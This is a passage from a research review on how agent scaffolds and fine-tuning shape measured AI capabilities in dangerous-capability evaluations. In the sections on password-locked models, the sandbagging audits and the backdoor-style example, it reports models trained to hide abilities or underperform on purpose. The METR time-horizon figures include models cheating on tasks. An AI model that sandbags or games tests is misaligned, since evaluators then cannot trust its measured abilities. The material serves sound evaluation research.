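*ClawsBench* concludes that native scaffolds already supply much of what the guidance contains. Written instructions in OpenClaw removed most of the native scaffolds' lead, which suggests that the lead did not come mainly from trained habits that only a native scaffold could bring out. Training may still affect how well a model performs without instructions.

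Which scaffold scores highest also depends on the kind of task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on general terminal work and professional workflows, but OpenHands beat Claude Code by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani relays a report that Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold. METR points out, about its own results, that most people use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so their designers have less reason to optimise them for long unattended tasks.

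Limits on time and output can create score differences that have little to do with skill or training. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and Li and colleagues found 34 Pi runs stuck on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which suits a scaffold with no default, and it got its best scores there on two of the three benchmarks. In one pair of runs, Kimi K3 made the same mistake with an image editor in Pi and in another scaffold. Pi waited until the whole task timed out, while the other scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds, and the model then found its error and passed.

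Developers' published scores can also include advantages that an ordinary user's scaffold lacks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers report scores 2% to 4% above the best open-source results for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. It attributes the margin to prompts, extra computing power and choosing among several candidate answers. None of these requires training the model in the scaffold.

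Many of the smaller differences may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measured how many tasks changed between pass and fail from one run to another. On its 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13% when the researchers repeated a run unchanged, 13% when they switched scaffolds and 26% when they switched models. A comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. The 36-point gain on CORE-Bench is too large to dismiss as noise, but most of the other differences come from single runs on fewer than 300 tasks, which need repeating.

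### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

A more capable model might cope with almost any reasonable scaffold, and Harness-Bench provides some support for this. Among its ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without one outlier). *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in public SWE-bench Verified results. OpenHands led mini-swe-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model.

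Scores also converge when a benchmark becomes easy. Opus 5.5 scored only 2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent, but its failure rates were 4.9% and 6.9%, so it failed about 40% more often in mini-swe-agent. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Stricter scoring can reveal variation that averages hide. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was the highest and varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points.

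Harder tasks show a different pattern. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the crashed runs excluded, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds for Anthropic's models were:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

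The prediction held on the easier questions but not the harder ones. The unequal tools may have inflated the gaps, but the tools differed in the same way for all three models. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with open models from Qwen and DeepSeek. An elaborate scaffold helped mainly the weaker models when the task was fixing software issues, but only the stronger models could use it well on more open-ended projects.

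The newest results on hard tasks, from *Finding the Right Fit*, also show no general decline. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, a difference of 27 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi, so Opus 5 did better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but clearly worse in Pi. Opus 5's score varied more across scaffolds than that of any of the three open models in the study, although DeepSeek V4 Pro solved too few tasks in any scaffold for its score to vary much. Each figure comes from one run per task, but the gap between Opus 5's two scores is about three standard errors.

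Stronger models therefore seem to need less help from a scaffold on tasks well within their ability, but not consistently less on tasks near the limit of that ability. Several of these scaffold effects are as large as the differences between leading models. Frontier models depend somewhat on particular scaffolds, as Claude's poor results in Codex show most clearly, but they do not reliably score highest in their developers' own scaffolds.

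## When a scaffold reveals an ability and when it adds one

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with one scaffold and 78% with another. The first scaffold may have kept the model from completing tasks it could do, or the second may have done part of those tasks for it. The scores fit both explanations, which imply different things about the model's ability.

A scaffold reveals an ability when it removes an obstacle to using what the model already computes, and adds one when it supplies information or work that the model lacks. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line for prompts. By its definition, a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single words from French to English. Asking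 the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Taken literally, this definition would count translation as latent in any model that can look up words in a dictionary pasted into the prompt, so it also needs to be restricted to reasonable prompts.

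### Cases from a broken parser to a tool that does the work

A parser that rejects a correct edit is the clearest example of an obstacle. When OpenCode could not read SWE-Lego's tool calls, those calls already specified what to do, and a working parser would only have allowed them to run. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, because the cause may be answer parsing or ambiguous wording. Petrov and Volkov's Claude Code entry also faced an obstacle because it had no connection to external machines, though adding one would only have let the model attempt the challenges that required it.

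Even a parser can do part of the task for the model. Dropping a field that the model invented doesn't change the model's edit. But if the text the model quoted occurs in three places and the parser selects the right one, the parser has supplied the location of the edit, which the model failed to specify.

Example calls in the prompt usually reveal an ability too. A base model may be able to list a folder but lack information about the command format the scaffold requires. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one example can be enough. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and an example shows which kind the questioner wants. If eight rules are equally plausible and the example fits only one, it removes three bits of uncertainty (log₂ 8) about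 the rule.

An example can also give away the solution, for instance by showing the exploit that the test requires. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore counts examples as eliciting reasoning only if the improvement carries over to new problems.

Retries are harder to classify when a checker knows the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, let GPT-3.5 revise its answers up to twice. In one condition, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision once they matched. In the other, the model had to judge for itself. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

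| Benchmark | First answer | Revision with the checker | Two revisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |

Each question in CommonSenseQA has five options. After a wrong first answer, two random guesses among the other four would be right half the time, which would raise the score to 87.9%. The checker could therefore account for nearly all of the gain. Random guessing would almost never work on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, so the model must have worked out the corrected answers itself. The checker only prevented it from changing the right ones. Newer models may judge their own work better, but the checker's contribution can be separated from theirs in the same way. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that many studies of self-correction had relied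 on answer information unavailable in real use.

In a hacking task, a checker in the scaffold often adds nothing, because a real attacker would get the same feedback from the target.

A chooser trained on human ratings, like the reward model METR built for GPT-4, both reveals ability and adds it. The model proposes every action, so a good choice shows that the model could propose it, but the judgement in choosing comes partly from the raters. Such judgement can be valuable and take little compute to add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined a technique in which a trained verifier rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the best. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, while training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute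 used for the original training.

In the most extreme case, the tool does the hard step itself. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, combines a language model with a symbolic engine. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine derives everything it can from the figure, the language model proposes an extra point, and the cycle repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion. The system performed about as well as a silver medallist, but crediting the language model with that result would be wrong because the engine does all the deduction.

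Researchers can measure the engine's own contribution by replacing the language model with fixed rules for adding points. AlphaGeometry's developers reported that such a version solved 18 of 30 olympiad problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) used better rules, which favour intersections, midpoints and reflections and also try random points, and reached gold-medal level. A scaffold's performance without the model thus depends on how much work its designers put into the part that replaces the model.

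Fine-tuning on a few hundred trajectories is the hardest case to classify. It changes the model instead of the scaffold, but evaluators use it for the same purpose as a scaffold. The 576 trajectories that Thangarajah and colleagues used contained Claude Code's format, a way of working, and another model's knowledge of how to repair software. Fine-tuning may reveal an ability when the model learns to imitate the format, but it would add one if the model learned how to make the repairs.

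### Where the line blurs

A claim about ability needs a reference set-up, such as "can repair this bug with a shell". Without one, a strict reading of the definition would count almost every tool as an addition. Even a command that prints a file would count, because it supplies information the model lacks, although the file is part of the task and a human programmer would read it too. If the reference set-up includes an ordinary shell, only what the scaffold provides beyond that shell counts as an addition.

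The amount of computing power also matters. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so "could produce the solution" is true of nearly any model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what a model can practically produce within a finite budget, and distinguish four situations:

| Where the behaviour lies | What it takes to produce it |
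|---|---|
| Basin | Ordinary sampling |
| Tail | Many attempts and a way to pick out the successes |
| Behind a barrier | Search, tools or feedback that preserve a chain of unlikely steps |
| Unsupported | New information or further learning |

They count the first two as elicitation. The third is near the boundary, where long agent tasks often fall. Suppose a task needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete run succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. A scaffold that detects each correct step and saves it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all.

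The model produced every step, but nobody would have seen the result without the scaffold. Whether the scaffold revealed an ability depends on what recognised the correct steps. If the model could recognise them itself, or if the program's running or crashing was enough to identify them, the scaffold only had to save the progress. If a human expert wrote a detector for each stage, those detectors contributed a large part of the solution.

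### Testing what a scaffold contributes

An evaluator can separate these contributions by keeping the scaffold fixed and replacing the model, first with a weaker one and then with something trivial, such as a script that guesses at random. Suppose two scaffolds both raise a model's score from 20% to 60%:

| Set-up | Model under test | Weaker model | Random script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 20% | 5% | 0% |
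| Scaffold X | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Scaffold Y | 60% | 55% | 40% |

Scaffold Y reaches 40% without any model, and the weaker model does almost as well in it as the stronger one, so most of the performance comes from the scaffold. Scaffold X needs the stronger model, which suggests that its gain depends on something in that model.

The CORE-Bench scores look more like scaffold X. Claude Code roughly doubled the gap between the best and worst of the four Claude models, and the older Opus 4.1 scored lower in it than in CORE-Agent. If Claude Code itself had done the hard part of the tasks, Opus 4.1's score should have risen too. Opus 4.5 probably had most of the ability to do those tasks already, whatever held it back in CORE-Agent.

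The test can make a scaffold that supplies a great deal look like scaffold X, because a weak model may never call the tool that does the hard step, or may call it wrongly. Replacing individual parts of the scaffold also helps, for example by making the chooser pick at random or giving the planner a plan with no useful content.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of multimodal models, takes a more formal approach. It measures performance on a step in three conditions: when the model has to manage the preceding steps itself, when it receives their correct results, and when it receives false ones. The difference between the first two shows how much managing the earlier steps lowers performance. An evaluator could adapt this to agents by giving the model, as text, the output of a tool suspected of adding the ability. If the model finishes the task in a plain loop with that text but fails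 without it, the tool supplied what the model was missing.

### Why a risk evaluator may want the combined figure

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work that puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. The reliability of this limit depends mainly on whether the evaluators are more capable than the adversaries they stand in for. The combined score is the right one for this purpose, including any part that the scaffold does alone, because it doesn't matter to an attacker whether the model or the scaffold produced the result.

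Many people can make such improvements. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning in the techniques they reviewed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and they suggest a safety margin like the one METR discusses. Redwood Research adds that developers can repeat the evaluation as scaffolds improve, but this protects people only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because a developer cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded.

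The combined figure is not enough to decide whether to release a particular model. In the table above, an attacker with scaffold X would drop from 60% to 10% if only the weaker model were available. With scaffold Y, the attacker would drop only to 55%, so withholding the stronger model would achieve little and the scaffold would be the greater concern. Claims about the model itself, such as that it is better at hacking than another or that training has removed an ability, also depend on whether the scaffold reveals an ability or adds one.

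### Fine-tuning as a way to find hidden abilities

A model may have an ability that none of the evaluator's prompts or scaffolds bring out, though fine-tuning sometimes can. Researchers rarely know which hidden abilities a model has, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they knew.

Researchers trained password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning the models without the password. The main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems), solving mathematics problems (12,500), explaining what was wrong with a piece of code (3,726) and answering multiple-choice questions (15,439). On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred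 demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations, recovered most of the ability in the code tasks. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

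These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. The researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the model, which probably made it easier to recover. In a test with tiny models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that this kind of fine-tuning does not measure what tools or scaffolds would add.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) built on earlier password-locking experiments, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), and made the hidden abilities harder to find. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model trained to underperform, but it sometimes also improved models without that training. An improvement therefore does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

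### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

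For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges using a terminal and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Scores on those challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than OpenAI's o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

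Neither fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs nor having gpt-oss propose several tool calls at each step and choose among them added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Many of those solutions are ones the model rarely produces, far out in the tail in Li and Liu's terms. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but on a live system the attempts would be easy to notice.

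The biology results improved much more, mainly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused and could browse the web. Removing refusals reveals knowledge the model already had, while browsing adds information. Neither mattered much in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused those tasks and the fine-tuned one did not try to browse in 74% of cases.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that cyber training helped so little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. This fits the larger gain that Zhuo and colleagues got from training Qwen3-32B on cyber trajectories. But gpt-oss still misjudged time limits, made tool-call errors and abandoned promising approaches. A better scaffold might have prevented some of these failures, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs was simple. The test's upper limit is therefore less certain than "worst case" implies. OpenAI's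 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

### Whether fine-tuning teaches the ability it is meant to reveal

Enough training can teach a model a skill it never had, so success after fine-tuning may not be evidence of what the original model could do. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave when a prompt contains the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this. Testing on different tasks from those used in training reduces the problem, but a model that deliberately underperforms might then do so only on the test tasks.

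A large improvement does not settle the question either. Li and Liu show that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model changes the relative probability of two responses *a* and *b* as follows:

```
log(q_a / q_b) = log(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β
```

Here *p* is a response's probability before training, *q* its probability after ideal training, *R* its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. If the better of two responses starts out 1,000 times less likely than the other, ideal training makes it the more likely one if its reward is higher by more than 6.9*β*. Training can therefore take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding with a response it could already produce.

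The main reply to the objection is that revealing an ability takes much less information than teaching one. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL). The loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so a surprising answer costs more. EDL adds up how much worse the model does on each new example, before training on it, than the finished model does on test examples:

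```
EDL = sum over examples of (loss before training on it − final test loss)
```

Suppose the loss starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.2. If one example brings it down, the EDL is 1.8 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 900 bits. The two finished models perform equally well, but the second absorbed 500 times as much information.

Experiments support this pattern. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and sometimes takes only one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which leaves little room for a new skill. An earlier study of small models, *Mechanistically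 analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), found that fine-tuning barely changes a relevant capability the model already has, and that further fine-tuning can revive one that seems lost.

These results are less reassuring for agents, because a multiple-choice answer carries very little information, while a trajectory can be thousands of words long. If each of 576 trajectories contained 20,000 tokens, the training set would hold about 11.5 million. By this standard, the CTF-Dojo gain, which appeared only with several hundred trajectories, looks more like a newly taught ability than a revealed one. Donoway and colleagues warn that models often learn the format first and quickly, so a rapid early gain may come from learning the format rather than from a hidden or new skill. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, which is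 harder to isolate when the answer is a long series of tool calls.

Comparing a model with a control avoids some of these problems. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. Models that already had the behaviour in some hidden form learned it more readily than controls that did not. In one test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was trained on three behaviours with 5% of those parameters allowed to change. It reached 64% of the score it got when all of them could change on falsely claiming to have run code, which it was known to do. It reached 0% on angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which it was not known to do. The models learned nothing when too few parameters could change, and the controls caught up when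 too many could.

That study was about tendencies rather than skills, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. But the same design could work for agents. An evaluator could fine-tune the model under test and a control model known to lack the ability on the same few trajectories, then test both on new tasks in the same scaffold. If both improved equally, the trajectories probably taught the skill or the format. If only the model under test improved, it probably had much of the ability already.

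## What an evaluator must know about a model's training

If a fair test of an AI system requires facts about how the developer trained it, inputs and outputs aren't enough. That would weaken one argument for testing AI systems by their behaviour, which is that an evaluator can set a task and score the result without understanding what happens inside the system, so the same method should work on any future kind of AI.

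How serious this is depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Let S(m, s) be the score of model *m* in scaffold *s*, let *τ* be a score high enough to cause concern, and let R be the set of scaffolds that a user or attacker could reasonably build. Then

```
m is able:     S(m, s) ≥ τ  for at least one s in R
m is unable:   S(m, s) < τ  for every s in R
```

One genuine success with any scaffold shows that a model can do a task, but to show that it can't, the evaluator has to test a few scaffolds and give a reason to think that the rest would not do much better.

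Decisions to release a model often rest on the claim that it can't do something dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about test tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges. The developer then has to explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model can't do those tasks, and that explanation fails if the scaffold fitted the model badly.

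### An argument that outside scores are too low

Four premises lead to the conclusion that outside evaluators may underestimate models by an unknown amount:

1. A model's score depends on how well the scaffold fits the model.
2. The best fit depends on facts about the model's training.
3. Outside evaluators often lack those facts.
4. Trying out many scaffolds is not a cheap substitute for knowing them.

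Small models fine-tuned in one scaffold can lose two thirds of their score in another, which is the clearest evidence that the fit between model and scaffold matters. For frontier models the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction to shorten a long history.

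METR reported a larger difference in November 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. If the two figures are comparable, METR's scaffold made the time horizon at least 2.7 times as long, an increase that would take about six months at METR's estimated pace of progress.

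The same result fits poorly with the premise about training. OpenAI intended this model for Codex, as the model's name suggests, so an evaluator who knew only that would have chosen the worse scaffold for METR's tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows. Bölük's hashline format also did better than familiar formats with many models, even though no developer had trained a model to use it.

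Facts about training are therefore useful clues to the best scaffold, but they don't determine it. They are most reliable for tool-call formats, because a mismatch can make the parser reject correct work, and less reliable for features such as compaction. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 to work with a compacted history, but managing the history also helped the models that Fan and colleagues tested in their own scaffold.

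### What outsiders can find out

Outside evaluators already have some of the relevant facts about how models were trained. OpenAI has published the harmony format and the code of Codex, and Anthropic has published several of the tool schemas it trained Claude on. An evaluator who uses the developer's own API can also leave many details of the format to the server.

Facts about a model's training are harder to get when the developer isn't involved. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its DeepSeek and Qwen evaluations as having no company involvement, and METR had to choose a call format for DeepSeek-R1 on its own. When an evaluator rents an open-weight model, the host's formatting is also unknown.

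Even for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, public information mostly covers how to write tool calls, with much less about the scaffolds used in training. Ronacher, for instance, could only infer that Anthropic trains its models in something like Claude Code.

An API can also limit which scaffolds are practical. The API METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not allow requests for several outputs at once, so METR's scaffold needed more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then. A smaller budget would have made little difference, because the model improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

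### Whether search can replace disclosure

Suppose an evaluator has to choose six settings, such as the edit format and the method for shortening the history, with three options each. There are 3⁶, or 729, possible scaffolds. Testing all of them on 50 tasks would cost about $365,000 at $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's large cyber runs. Changing one setting at a time from a sensible default requires only 13 scaffolds and costs $6,500. The cheaper search can miss settings that help only in combination, but it should reveal any single setting that seriously hurts performance.

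Some evidence suggests that modest searches work. Less than a week of tuning noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks, and in METR's 2026 comparison, its general scaffolds matched Claude Code and Codex.

Time is often scarcer than money. In its early guide to testing autonomous capabilities, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the recommended elicitation within a month, but in 2024 it had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview. A few days of work on the scaffold substantially improved the model's performance as an agent. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. After the model's release, scaffolds such as AIDE raised its coding performance further.

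One METR researcher estimated, from experience with earlier models, that a small amount of effort fixes about half of the failures METR classifies as spurious. METR therefore could not have assumed that every failure that looked fixable would become a success.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compare the time evaluators need with the time they get in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to METR's month. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

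The argument is therefore strongest when a model behaves unlike its predecessors and the deadline is short. When a model resembles earlier ones, the evaluator can start with settings that already worked and spend the time checking them.

### What carries over to a new kind of model

Evaluators can run behavioural tests on new models in much the same way as before, by choosing tasks, timing human experts, practising on separate tasks, reading failed runs and scoring results. They may need to change the settings, because the parser, tool schemas, instructions, retry rule, context management and token budget all have to suit the model under test, as METR found with DeepSeek-V3.

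A future system that didn't produce text would need a different interface before anyone could test it as an agent. Someone always has to connect a system's outputs to the task, and the evaluator needs to know enough about the system to do this well. This takes more than a set of tasks and a scoring program, though it doesn't require a theory of how the system works inside.

### Facts worth disclosing

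Six facts about training would help most. An evaluator can partly replace each of them with an experiment:

| Fact about training | Why it matters | What an evaluator can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Format of tool calls and edits, including mistakes the training tools accepted | A strict parser may reject correct work | Compare formats and count rejected calls in long sessions |
| Scaffolds in which the model trained | The model may rely on their tools or order of work | Compare the native scaffold with a plain loop |
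| Treatment of earlier reasoning | The model may repeat work if the scaffold removes it | Run the same tasks with and without it |
| Method of compacting the history | The model may lose track after an unfamiliar kind of summary | Compare summaries with shortened tool results |
| Signals about the remaining budget | The model may stop early or run out of tokens | Show the remaining budget in half of the runs |
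| Use of subagents | The model may expect to delegate parts of a task | Offer subagents in some runs |

The table includes subagents mostly by analogy with its other rows. A model that has practised delegating may do worse alone, but the experiments on training scaffolds did not isolate this effect.

Current disclosure proposals largely overlook these facts. Charnock and colleagues sort what a company could tell evaluators into three levels, from minimal to comprehensive. The minimal level includes the system prompt and the tools and scaffolds available to the deployed model, which may differ from those used in training. The architecture of the agent scaffold appears only at the comprehensive level. Their items on training data cover topics, proportions, sources and filtering, but not call formats or training scaffolds. A company that disclosed everything at the comprehensive level would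 share examples from its fine-tuning data, and might reveal both by accident, since a single agent trajectory shows the call format and many features of the scaffold.

Charnock and colleagues put scaffold architecture at the top level because it can contain sensitive intellectual property. That concern is fair for the full code and prompts of an unreleased product, but less convincing for the six facts in the table. A developer could probably state those on one page without revealing its datasets or reward design, and some developers have already published several of them.

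A company can also give evaluators a recommended set-up without explaining why it works. OpenAI says it shares guidance on maximum elicitation and asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. Such guidance saves time, but a company that wants to release a model benefits from low scores on dangerous tasks. Even an honest recommendation can be wrong for the evaluator's tasks, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's poor result in Codex suggests. Evaluators should therefore treat the recommended scaffold as one candidate among several.

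### A working procedure

The evaluator should first decide what claim the test should support. OpenAI distinguishes claims about the best performance a capable user could get, how models compare, and how strong safeguards are. Comparing models requires the same scaffold, or the same fixed set of scaffolds, for every model, while estimating best performance requires the strongest credible scaffold for each one. The best practices for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, also cover objectives before the later steps of an evaluation.

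The next step is to set aside some tasks for development and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise the search itself inflates the result. Suppose 13 scaffolds are equally good, and two runs of the same scaffold disagree on 13% of tasks, as they did on the hardest tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. With 50 development tasks,

```
noise in one score      = sqrt(0.13 / (2 · 50)) ≈ 3.6 points
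average best of 13      ≈ true score + 1.67 · 3.6 points
                        ≈ true score + 6 points
```

where 1.67 is the average maximum of 13 draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning scaffold would look 6 points better than it is through luck alone. Running it on fresh tasks removes this bias.

An evaluator can reasonably start with three scaffolds: a plain loop with a shell, the developer's own scaffold, and one that adds compaction or chooses among several proposed actions. Anything known about the model's training should guide the default settings. If the model scores about the same with all three on the development tasks, a large undiscovered gain is less likely. If the scores differ widely, performance evidently depends on how well the scaffold fits the model, and it is worth spending more time looking for a better one.

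The evaluator then reads a sample of failed runs and fixes the spurious failures. Some will remain in the final test, and their effect on the score is roughly

```
corrected score = S + (1 − S) · q · r
```

where *S* is the measured success rate, *q* is the share of failures that are spurious, and *r* is the chance that a repaired run would succeed. If *S* is 40% and half of the failures are spurious, counting them all as successes, as METR's guidelines recommend, gives 70%. If only half of the repaired runs would succeed, the corrected score is 55%. Rerunning a few repaired failures gives an estimate of *r*.

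METR did a version of this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or required the agent to do things its set-up did not allow. Removing them lengthened the model's time horizon by about 28%. METR warns that this correction is biased upwards because METR checked only failed runs. GPT-5's time horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks distorted the absolute figures without changing the comparison between the two models.

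It is best to fix a stopping rule before the search begins. For example, the evaluator could stop when two consecutive rounds of changes each add less than 5 points on the development tasks. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, the noise in the difference between two scores is about 2.5 points, so a gain of 5 points would usually be distinguishable from noise. If access ends while scores are still rising, the result is only a lower limit. OpenAI gives the same advice about token budgets and cites AISI's cyber ranges, where performance improved by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and was still rising at the end.

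The final report should give a range and explain what produces it. METR's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much the treatment of doubtful runs can matter:

| Set-up and scoring | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Codex, on a similar set of tasks | Under 1 hour |
| METR's scaffold, standard scoring | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| The same, without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| The same, counting cheating as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
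| The same, with both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The 95% interval for the standard estimate ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering. A better scaffold would have had to raise the standard estimate more than sevenfold to reach 20 hours, so METR could draw a conclusion without finding the best scaffold. A hidden elicitation gap matters more as models get closer to a dangerous level.

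METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A score that counts cheating as success could be far too high. The scaffold may also have contributed to the cheating, since METR believes its prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

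### What access gives evaluators in practice

METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally repeat the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions. Its published summary of the answers covers whether training had suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. The summary doesn't mention call formats or training scaffolds, and the assurance would cover them only if OpenAI knew they affected performance and considered the effect drastic. METR did not verify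 the answers independently.

By early 2026, access to a model's reasoning had become more common. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. Raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model misread a tool result or gave up, but it doesn't reveal which scaffolds the model trained in.

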